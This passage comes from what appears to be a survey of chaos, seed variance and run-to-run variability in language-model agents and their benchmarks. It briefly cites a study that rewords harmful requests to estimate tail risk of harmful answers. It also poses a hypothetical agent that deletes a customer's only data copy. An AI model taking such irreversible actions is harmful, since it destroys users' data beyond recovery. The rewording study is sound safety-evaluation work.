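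Researchers tested what happens when the top two tokens are close by adjusting the embedding of the prompt "The capital of France is" until two tokens had almost equal logits. They then mapped which token had the higher logit at each point on a fine grid of displacements up to $10^{-8}$. The maps looked like scattered black and white dots, whereas a smooth function would have produced a simple boundary between the two tokens. About 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens, and each map contained roughly 800 separate regions.

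These results show that a rounding error can decide a near-tie almost arbitrarily, but they don't show that the trained model is chaotic. A single pass doesn't repeat one update rule over time. The irregularity also depends on the arithmetic, whereas small differences in a chaotic system would keep growing even with exact arithmetic. With 64-bit numbers, the three ranges moved to much smaller displacements. When Islam and colleagues averaged 100 passes with tiny random noise added, their sensitivity estimate fell from over 900 to about 600, close to the 615 given by the derivative.

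Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains many failures in systems of several cooperating agents, but this is a guess, because their experiments didn't include any agents.

### The dispute over chaos

Jaca and colleagues argue that text generation has the main features of chaos. Normalisation keeps the hidden vectors within bounds, the text remains coherent, and two nearly identical starts lead to lasting differences. They also found that hidden vectors from the last layer occupied far fewer dimensions than available, and that plots of when the vectors came close to earlier ones resembled plots for known chaotic systems. These last two findings are weaker evidence, since vectors could return to similar values simply because the text returns to the same topic or format.

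Because tokens are discrete, a model that can see only a fixed number of recent tokens has a finite number of possible contexts, so greedy decoding must eventually repeat itself. This is a common objection to calling such a model chaotic, but it is not very informative because the number of contexts is so large. With the 151,936 tokens in this model's vocabulary, there are more than $10^{51}$ possible texts of just ten tokens. Any computer simulation of a chaotic system also has a finite number of states, and researchers still find it useful to call such systems chaotic.

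A more serious objection is that the exponent describes infinitely small displacements, which almost never change the output of greedy decoding, just as they almost never change the choice of an agent that always takes its top-ranked action. Until a token changes, the difference can pass through only a limited number of layers, so it can't keep growing exponentially from token to token. Judged by the exponent, a transformer with greedy decoding isn't chaotic, although it can be extremely sensitive to changes of a realistic size. The simulated spiking networks with stable chaos are similar.

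Yuan and colleagues' comparison of number formats allows a rough check for exponential growth. Rounding errors in FP32 are about 65,000 times smaller than in BF16. If differences grew exponentially at a rate $\lambda$ per token, switching to FP32 would delay the first different token by about $\ln(65{,}000)/\lambda$, or $11/\lambda$, tokens. At $\lambda = 0.16$, a typical value for the walking robots, this would be about 70 tokens, and most long answers would still diverge. Instead, divergence almost disappeared. Near-ties explain this more easily, because a smaller error can change which token is chosen only when the tie is closer, and closer ties are rarer.

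The prediction-horizon formula may not apply to a language model, so a tester should check that it does before using it. If small errors change tokens mainly when the top candidates are nearly tied, making the initial error 100 times smaller should make changed tokens roughly 100 times rarer, instead of delaying them by a fixed number of steps.

Farid's survey lists the divergence of similar generations as measured and the exponent of text generation as unmeasured. These entries are compatible because Jaca and colleagues showed that runs diverge but didn't obtain a reliable rate. Farid also describes work by Jones (2026) on a modified process that feeds back a probability-weighted average of the possible next tokens instead of choosing one. That process is continuous, and Jones found both repeating loops and chaos with positive exponents over finite times. Ordinary generation chooses a single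 token, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

An experimenter could measure the real process by treating a changed token like a flipped unit in a network of on-off units. The experimenter would replace one token with a near-synonym, continue both texts with greedy decoding, and track the edit distance between them. The average distance over many texts and positions would show whether the two texts tend to return to the same wording or move further apart. Replacing a token would also avoid displacements that are too small to have any effect.

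The limit on growth doesn't apply to every language model. Mamba networks update a hidden state at each token, and looped models run the same layers several times before producing each token. In both, a difference can pass through the same update rule many times without changing a token. Whether looped models develop repeating cycles in their hidden vectors is an open question, according to Farid.

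### Repetition loops

Language models can also get stuck repeating the same phrase or sentence, which is their closest equivalent to the maze agents' limit cycles. Farid ran two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, on 40 prompts each, generating 320 tokens per prompt with greedy decoding. For each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop. GPT-2's loops were between 4 and 53 tokens long.

A loop becomes harder to leave as it continues, because each repetition adds another copy of the text to the context, which makes the model more likely to repeat it. For each cycle, Farid measured the smallest gap between the logit of the next token in the loop and the highest logit among all other tokens. In GPT-2, the median gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth.

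With only one competitor, the chance of leaving the loop at that token is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap. At a temperature of 0.5, a gap of 0.36 gives a chance of about one in three, and a gap of 3.63 gives about one in 1,400. With greedy decoding, a rounding error would have to close the whole gap to change the token. Two copies that have settled into the same loop are thus very unlikely to separate, although a difference that arises earlier could lead them into different loops.

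Random sampling gets the models out of loops if the temperature is high enough. At a temperature of 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's 200-token texts and 74% of Pythia's ended in a loop. At most 6% did at 0.7, and none did at 0.9 or above. Larger models were harder to get out of loops. In four Pythia models with between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, the median gap at which the loops levelled off rose with size from 3.0 to 4.8.

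Repetition can persist despite random sampling when it involves whole texts instead of exact tokens. Farid cites an experiment by Z. Wang and colleagues (2025) in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output. The text settled into alternating between two versions, even though the program sampled the tokens at random.

Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B, a newer reasoning model, 18 school-level maths problems and allowed it 1,024 tokens for each. At a temperature of 0.2, it never fell into an exact loop, but on 13 of the problems it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words until it ran out of tokens. A tester who looked only for exact repetition would have missed this failure. The model reached the answer in 28% of its attempts at 0.2, 61% at 0.6 and 22% at 1.0, though the exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few problems.

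## How much scores vary between training seeds and between runs

Two runs of a language model can choose different words when two are almost equally likely and still both solve the problem, so runs that differ in their output can get the same score. Scores can vary by chance because training produced a different network, the test contained different tasks, or the same agent handled the same task differently on another attempt. Many experiments measure only one of these sources of variation.

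### What each experiment can see

Suppose a researcher trains $S$ networks from different seeds, gives all of them the same $N$ tasks, and lets each network attempt each task $R$ times. The variance of the average score is then roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S\,N\,R}$$

The three variances describe how much the networks differ in average score, how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and how much one network's score varies between attempts at the same task. (If some networks are good at different tasks from others, there is a fourth term, with denominator $SN$.) Extra attempts shrink only the term for variation between attempts.

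Testing a network from only one seed can make a result look much more precise than it is. Suppose that on one task, networks from different seeds have a standard deviation of 10 points and the episodes of any one network have a standard deviation of 20. Fifty episodes of one network give an average with an apparent standard error of 2.8 points. But another seed would typically have changed that average by about 10 points, which can't be seen from the fifty episodes. Testing five networks for ten episodes each takes the same number of episodes and gives a standard error of 5.3 points, which includes the variation between seeds.

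| Experiment | What its results can show |
|---|---|
| One network, one attempt per task | Tasks and runs mixed together, seeds not at all |
| One network, several attempts per task | Tasks and runs separately, seeds not at all |
| Several networks, one attempt per task | Tasks, with seeds and runs mixed together |
| Several networks, several attempts per task | All three separately |

A researcher who compares only the total scores of repeated runs also misses the variation between tasks, because every run contains the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right, model B gets 52 right, and each gives the same answers every time, so repeating the test would never change the scores. With a fresh set of 100 questions, though, a score would typically shift by about five, so the test gives no good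 reason to think that B is better in general. Researchers can ignore the variation between tasks only if they don't care about other tasks, for example when the test is a list of specific open problems.

### One changed weight at the start of training

A new training seed changes many random draws at once. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a change can produce a different network. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and copied it partway through. They changed the copy's weights slightly and trained both networks to the end with identical random draws.

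To compare two finished networks with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, they blended the weights in different proportions $\alpha$ and measured the loss $\ell$, the error that training tries to reduce:

$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\big[\ell(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\big]$$

If the blends do much worse than the two originals, the networks have settled on separate solutions.

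At the very start of training, changing a single weight produced a large barrier. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers, and after the halfway point only large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. Increasing the learning rate more slowly and using a wider, shallower network both made the start of training more stable, but together they did not remove the sensitivity.

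Two networks can also look different only because the same neurons appear in a different order. Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons to match as well as they could, and the barriers did not shrink, so the networks had probably learned different functions. They had all been trained long enough to reach similar accuracy, however, so the experiment shows that a tiny early change leads to a different network, which may well have the same score. It also suggests that fixing the training seed may not be enough to get the same network twice, since a rounding difference in the first few steps could plausibly act like a changed weight.

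Pre-trained networks were usually far more stable than randomly initialized ones. But among language models adapted to new tasks, the one with the longest pre-training had the largest barriers on two of the tasks.

Neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially during training, as differences in a chaotic system would, and the curves for different sizes of perturbation were almost indistinguishable. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, did find exponential growth, but with unusually large learning rates. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and changed every initial weight by at most 0.00000001. At a learning rate of 10, the distance between the copies nearly doubled with every pass through the data for about 30 passes, an exponent of 0.68 per pass.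 They saw no such growth at small learning rates. Networks reached 90% accuracy fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, close to where the growth became universal, so sensitivity during training doesn't have to make the result worse.

Both groups used fixed data. In reinforcement learning, a network's actions determine the data it receives, so a difference between two networks also changes what each learns from next. With several learners, each one's training also changes the others' environment. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the learners' parameters as the state of one dynamical system, with each learning update as a step. They looked for pairs of moments in a training run when the parameters were nearly the same, and measured how quickly the run's course after the later moment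 diverged from its course after the earlier one.

The largest exponent was about zero in four of their five settings. It was 0.039 in Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. This is weak evidence of chaos because the two stretches of training receive different random draws, so noise can push them apart, and the researchers describe the behaviour as cyclical. Seeds can disagree even when the exponent is near zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with one common method of exploration, the learners settled at one of two end points.

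### Too few seeds

Henderson, Islam and colleagues made the variation in scores between training runs a prominent issue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained ten agents to run in the HalfCheetah simulator, using the same algorithm and settings and changing only the seed. They then averaged the results in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test of the difference gave p = 0.0016.

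This demonstration shows only what can happen, because the published figure gives just one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. The broader results are a better guide to the size of the problem, and they show that enough seeds for one task can be far too few for another. With five seeds, the 95% interval for PPO's average return on HalfCheetah ran from 1,920 to 4,165, or about 37% either side of the mean. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the same algorithm's interval was only about 5% either side.

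According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some averaged only their best runs. Averaging only the best runs biases the result upwards. If returns follow a bell curve, the best five of ten runs average about 0.7 standard deviations above the true mean, so an algorithm can appear to beat an identical one only because its developers discarded more runs.

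*Let's Play Again* (2019) pointed out that researchers had begun to train several agents to account for the seed, but paid less attention to how much a single trained agent's scores varied between runs. The paper calls such an agent a "seeded model" and measures its variability separately, in Atari games.

Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that the move to larger benchmarks, which take more compute to run, had led researchers to evaluate only a few runs per task, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recounts. Reporting has improved since, but the number of runs remains small. Several of the recent studies described above used three to six seeds, and the study of multi-agent learning gives 95% intervals over eight. An interval shows how uncertain the average is, although with three seeds the interval itself is a rough estimate.

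### Sixty thousand coding runs

The best evidence on run-to-run variation in language-model agents comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which an agent edits a program and automated tests check whether the problem is fixed. They combined three models with two scaffolds (programs that let a model run commands and read the results) and ran each combination at the temperature its developers recommend and at temperature 0. Ten runs of each of these 12 configurations gave 60,000 trajectories.

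The table shows the average percentage of problems solved and the standard deviation between the ten runs.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
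| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym, for example, solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature. This gap tends to widen as researchers add runs, so the standard deviation is a better figure to compare between studies. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. A rise from 31% to 33% between one run of an old version and one run of a new version is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

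Temperature 0 did not make scores more repeatable, because rounding can still decide which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. The standard deviation was the same or higher at temperature 0 in all six comparisons. With ten runs per configuration, the increases could be due to chance, but a large reduction would have shown up. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 to 15 points, so a tester who chose it for repeatability would have measured a much weaker agent.

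Some effects are far larger than the noise. For example, Devstral-2 solved nearly twice as many problems with nano-agent as with R2E-Gym, and a single run of each would have shown the difference.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of capability, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The finding that identical agents get different scores still stands, but the size of the variation may not carry over to other benchmarks. A model that remembers a solution will probably solve that problem every time, which reduces the variation. An overly strict test may accept one correct solution and reject another, which increases it.

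### How early the runs diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues also recorded the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. It was nearly always within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median was the 5th token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were the 9th and the 32nd. Since a trajectory may contain many thousands of tokens, setting the temperature to 0 delays the first difference only slightly.

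One of their examples comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task was to change how a class called Paginator, which divides long lists into pages, behaves in a loop. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th token, the first run began a plan to search for the Paginator class, while the second began a plan to check the Django source code. The first run then searched one file, and the second searched the whole directory. The first run failed because it put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. The second looked at the code more carefully and solved the task.

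The example doesn't show that a slight difference in wording caused the failure, because the runs could have diverged again at any later token, and the first might still have succeeded. To test this, a researcher could restart the agent many times from each version of the 94th token and compare the success rates. If the rates were equal, the early difference would have changed the agent's path but not its chance of solving the task.

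### One attempt or five

A single percentage doesn't show whether an agent solves the same problems each time. Two further measures do. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent attempts a task $m$ times and has $c$ successes and $f$ failures, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{f}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

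A benchmark's pass@k and pass^k scores are the averages of its task scores. The binomial coefficient $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $m$. Suppose an agent solves a task in eight of ten attempts. Any five of the ten include at least one success, so the task's pass@5 score is 1. Of the 252 possible sets of five attempts, 56 contain only successes, so its pass^5 score is about 0.22.

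DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of problems in a single run (pass@1), 52.9% in at least one of five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5).

An agent with a 34.4% chance of solving each task on every attempt would have a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. An agent that always solved the same 34.4% of tasks and never solved the rest would score 34.4% on both. DeepSWE-preview lies between these two cases. Devstral-2 with nano-agent is closer to the second, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

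Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound and pass^k a pessimistic one. Both move further from pass@1 as $k$ grows, so neither is a strict limit. A user benefits from a high pass@5 only if something, such as a set of tests, can pick out the successful attempt. In their experiments, the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between the best and worst cases, but pass@5 and pass^5 differed by 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym.

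### Splitting the variance

The run-to-run spread is enough to estimate how much of the variation lies between tasks. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the agent solves task $i$, and $\bar p$ the average over all tasks. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result, from a task picked at random, splits into two parts:

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between tasks}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{between runs}}$$

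For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, the total variance in pass/fail results is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226. The score over 500 tasks had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. If the results of different tasks are independent, the variance between runs for a single task averages 500 × 0.015², or 0.113. The remaining 0.113 comes from differences between tasks, so each source accounts for about half of the total.

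Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7 points. The pass@5 and pass^5 figures provide a check on how much of the variance in outcomes lies between tasks. If the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for unknown probabilities, a share of one half would imply a pass@5 of about 59% and a pass^5 of 13%. A share of 60% would imply about 54% and 17%, which is closer to the measured 52.9% and 15.5%, so the true share is probably somewhat above half.

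The same numbers show that a run's path is only loosely connected to its score. Two runs on the same task have different outcomes with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which averages about 0.2 for this agent. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge in the first 1% of their tokens, yet about four out of five pairs have the same outcome. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the run-to-run spread implies that only about a quarter of the variance is between runs and that two runs have the same outcome on about 88% of the tasks.

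Repeating the test reduces only the uncertainty from variation between runs. If the 500 tasks are a sample from a larger set of similar problems, the standard error of one run of DeepSWE-preview is about 2.1 points. Averaging ten runs lowers it only to 1.6 points, because the sampling of tasks alone contributes 1.5.

### Intraclass correlation

The share of the variance that lies between tasks has a name, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), and psychologists and medical researchers have long used it to judge how reliable a measurement is. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting it for agents:

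$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}+\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}$$

At an ICC of 1, the agent gets the same result on a task every time. At 0, the tasks don't differ and all the variation comes from differences between runs. By a convention from medicine, values of 0.75 or more are good, values from 0.50 to 0.75 are moderate and lower values are poor. By that standard, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym has a moderate ICC.

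They ran two models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, which tests multi-step reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty. The last column below is calculated from their variances.

| Level and model | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two attempts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
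| Level 2, GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

On Level 3, two attempts by GPT-5 at the same question have different outcomes about twice as often as two by GPT-4o (last column), yet Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the ICC that GPT-5 is much more consistent. GPT-4o fails almost every Level 3 question almost every time, so its attempts usually have the same outcome. Its ICC is still low because its success rate hardly differs between questions, and its few successes account for most of the little variance there is. A low ICC can therefore mean either that an agent is erratic or that the test is much too hard for it.

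This problem disappears when the agents are equally accurate. If two agents both score 73%, two attempts would disagree on about 13% of the questions for an agent with an ICC of 0.66, and on about 28% for an agent with an ICC of 0.30. When accuracies differ, the chance that two attempts disagree is easier to interpret than the ICC.

The same caution applies to their advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. On FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information from several documents, GPT-5 with search scored 77.3% with an ICC of 0.496, and GPT-4o with search scored 63.5% with an ICC of 0.735. GPT-5 was in fact less consistent, since two attempts at the same question disagreed about 18% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. But an agent can become more accurate and less consistent at the same time. Whether the gain is real depends on its size relative to its standard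 error, and with only 50 questions, the 95% intervals for the two accuracy scores overlap.

The formula in this paper overestimates the ICC when there are few attempts per question. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two attempts to 0.304 with 64. The formula measures the differences between tasks from each task's average result, and with few attempts those averages still contain much run-to-run noise. Subtracting that noise, the usual correction, would remove most of the bias. The paper's advice to use 8 to 16 attempts for simpler tasks and at least 32 for complex ones may therefore be more cautious than necessary.

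### Steadier results

Results on other benchmarks appear to vary much less. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can pass on items such as access tokens and signed web addresses unaltered and before they expire. A simulated clock controls the time, a program checks the result, and the models run at temperature 0. Of the 733 model-task pairs with repeated runs, 86.6% gave the same result every time. Eight of the 33 tasks caused most of the disagreement, and many of these required the agent to act within a tight time limit or recover from a failed request.

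This steadiness comes partly from the simulated clock and the strict checks, which remove the environment as a source of noise, and partly from low scores. Several of the models solved almost nothing, and a model that always fails gets the same result every time. Judging by its run-to-run spread, Qwen3-32B with nano-agent would give the same result in three runs on about 93% of the SWE-bench tasks, because it rarely solves any of them. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, it would be about 66%.

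Even when runs agree on most tasks, their total scores can vary if the benchmark has few tasks. If three runs disagree on 13.4% of tasks, the variance between runs averages about 0.045 per task. With 33 tasks, a single run's score then has a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points, more than twice what is typical on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging three runs, as the benchmark does, reduces it to 2.1 points, so GPT-5.2's 4-point lead over GPT-5 could be noise.

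*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that builds data-processing programs. The system gave the same result across runs on 78% of tasks, while its overall pass rate varied by up to 4 points in either direction.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a change to an agent improves its score on a fixed set of tasks. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the smallest gain worth detecting. The number of runs needed for each version is about

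$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$, two identical agents will appear to differ 5% of the time, and with $z_\beta = 0.84$, the test will detect a real gain of size $\Delta$ 80% of the time. At a spread of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)², or about 9 runs per version. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. A 5-point gain takes only 2, but two runs are too few to check that the spread is 1.5 points.

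Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 hours of GPU time for 80 runs of the two models they hosted themselves, or roughly 44 hours per run. At that rate, the 72 runs needed in total to test for a 1-point gain would take about 3,200 hours. Many developers will reasonably decide that detecting such a small gain isn't worth that much computing time, but they can't claim a 1-point gain without doing enough runs to detect it.

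When both versions attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task can detect a smaller difference from the same runs. Tasks that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other, so subtracting their results on each task removes much of the variation caused by difficulty. Wang gives an example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half. If the two scores are treated as unrelated, they must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

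Averaging helps this much because, once task difficulty cancels out, most of the remaining noise usually comes from differences between runs. In one case, Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two models trained from the same starting point. The tasks contributed only about a sixth as much to the standard error of the difference as the runs did. A task-by-task comparison using one attempt per problem gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, which is inconclusive. Averaging the results from five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5, which is strong evidence. For a single agent's score, the tasks can matter as much as the runs, as they do for DeepSWE-preview. Repeated attempts therefore help more when comparing two similar agents than when estimating how well one agent would do on new problems.

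For estimating one agent's score, it is better to add tasks. If a tester can afford $B$ attempts in total and spreads them over $n$ tasks, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{B}$$

If the total number of attempts is fixed, run-to-run variation adds the same amount to the variance of the mean score however the attempts are divided among tasks, so it's best to use as many different tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, when scores vary five times as much between tasks as between runs, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each.

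Repeated attempts at the same tasks can't make up for having few tasks. GPT-5 scored 44.2% over 1,664 attempts on GAIA's Level 3, which would give a standard error of 1.2 points if all the attempts were independent. But the level has only 26 questions, and the 95% interval that accounts for this runs from 28% to 60%.

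## What a single evaluation run can predict

A tester who has run an agent once usually wants to know how it will behave after release. The evidence on sensitivity suggests an argument that one run is almost useless for this:

1. Trained agents are sensitive to small changes.
2. Deployment always differs at least slightly from the test.
3. The agent will therefore follow a different trajectory in deployment.
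4. The outcome of the test is therefore a poor guide to the outcome in deployment.

Many trained agents are sensitive to small perturbations, but not all. The simulated walkers had positive exponents, and the coding agents' runs nearly always diverged within the first 1% of their tokens, but the maze agents returned to their loops after a push. A tester therefore has to measure the sensitivity of the particular agent being tested.

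It is safer to assume that deployment will differ from the test. A camera rarely records exactly the same image twice, and a language model on a shared server may round numbers differently on each request. The main exceptions are closed settings, such as a game that restarts from a saved state.

Rewording a request can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models they tested. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance for the worst of the 25 rewordings.

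A small perturbation will noticeably change even a sensitive agent's trajectory only if the task is longer than the agent's prediction horizon. A 20-step task may be too short.

The argument is weakest where it infers different outcomes from different trajectories. This inference requires outcomes to vary about as much as trajectories do, and often they don't. DeepSWE-preview's runs diverged almost at once, yet two runs on the same task had the same outcome about four times out of five. Mandl and colleagues suggest asking which differences persist into later stages of the work. Two programs with different code may meet the same requirement and behave identically wherever it matters.

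### Stable averages under chaos

The average temperature for a month next year is easy to predict, although nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day in that month. *Climate predictions* (2013) describes climate as the long-term average of chaotic weather. A weather forecast depends on the current state of the atmosphere, whereas a climate forecast depends mainly on boundary conditions, such as the amount of sunlight.

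The blog post *How chaotic is chaos?* shows the same thing with the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic system with three variables. Changing one parameter from 10 to 10.000000000000001 made the solution diverge from the original at around time 45. Both solutions still trace the system's butterfly-shaped attractor, and a long enough run gives accurate averages.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate the point with the logistic map, which is simple enough to work out the numbers. In its most chaotic form, it is

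$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$$

where $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Its exponent is ln 2, so a small gap doubles at each step on average, and two runs that start $10^{-10}$ apart are unrelated after about 33 steps. But from almost any start, the long-run average of $x$ is 0.5. The values have a standard deviation of 0.35 and are uncorrelated from step to step, so the average over $T$ steps has a standard deviation of $0.35/\sqrt{T}$. The averages of two 10,000-step runs will typically differ by only about 0.005. One such run therefore predicts the next run's average very well, but is no help in predicting its value at step 5,000.

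An agent's score can be as steady as the climate if it is averaged over the run, nearly all runs end up on the same attractor, and each run is long enough to cover that attractor many times. The environment also has to stay the same, because changing it can change the score, just as a change in the amount of sunlight changes the climate.

Many evaluation runs are too short to give a precise estimate of an agent's long-run average reward. *Committor Functions for Climate Phenomena at the Predictability Margin* (2021), a study of El Niño, explains that long-run statistics describe a system only after its mixing time, when its state no longer depends on where it started. Suppose a walking robot's reward has a standard deviation of 0.2 and takes about 50 steps to become unrelated to its earlier values. A 1,000-step episode then contains about 20 independent readings, so its average reward has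 a standard error of about 0.045. A 100-step episode contains only about two, which raises the standard error to about 0.14.

If there are several basins of attraction, a longer run doesn't give a better estimate of the average over runs. Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe two starting states that differ only in the last digit a computer can store, yet one leads to the goal and the other to failure. Suppose a walker settles into a gait that earns 0.97 points per step in 90% of its runs, and ends up on the floor earning 0.2 points per step in the other 10%. The average over all runs is 0.89, but any sufficiently long run will score close to either 0.97 or 0.2.

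Averages are also a poor guide when an agent can do something irreversible. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of deleting the only copy of a customer's data on each task, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 tasks. Good work on later tasks doesn't restore the data. Mandl and colleagues point out that if nobody can reverse or compensate for an effect, the check may have to come before the action.

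Finally, a pass-or-fail result isn't an average over the run, so a longer attempt doesn't make a coding agent's result on one task steadier. The agent's average over 500 tasks is fairly steady.

### Perfect repetition and later failure

A single run can mislead a tester even when the agent damps small differences. Suppose a delivery robot always takes its top-ranked action. If it starts to the right of a certain line on the floor, it passes a pillar and reaches the door, but if it starts to the left, it drives into a corner and stays there. Both end points are stable, so the robot's Lyapunov exponent is negative in either case.

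The tester starts the robot 1 millimetre to the right of the line, and it reaches the door in all 1,000 runs. In the warehouse, staff aim for the same spot, but the starting position varies with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, and the robot gets stuck 42% of the time. Ten test runs with the same variation in starting position would have had a 99.6% chance of including at least one failure.

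Fixed seeds and batch-invariant computation can make a run repeat exactly. A developer can then replay a failure with more detailed logging, or change one line of the program and see whether the failure disappears. An auditor with access to the same system can check that a published transcript came from the stated model. But 1,000 exact repeats provide only one independent observation, so their standard deviation of zero is not evidence that the agent would do equally well under another seed.

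If a tester fixes a list of 100 different seeds in advance, anyone can reproduce the whole set of runs, and the set still shows how much the results vary. Exact repetition may not be necessary for audits. Mandl and colleagues propose recording the starting state, the execution path, the result of the final check and the accepted state, so that a reviewer can trace how a result came about.

### Four things a tester may want to predict

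How much one run can predict depends on the question. The tester may want to predict the agent's next attempt at the same task, its average score over many tasks, the score of another network trained the same way, or the worst thing the agent will ever do.

For the next attempt at the same task, a single run can be quite informative. Let $\bar p$ be the agent's average success rate on a benchmark, and $\rho$ the share of the variance in results that lies between tasks (the intraclass correlation). If attempts at a task are independent, the chance of success on the next one is

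$$\bar p + \rho(1-\bar p)\ \text{ after a success}, \qquad \bar p(1-\rho)\ \text{ after a failure}.$$

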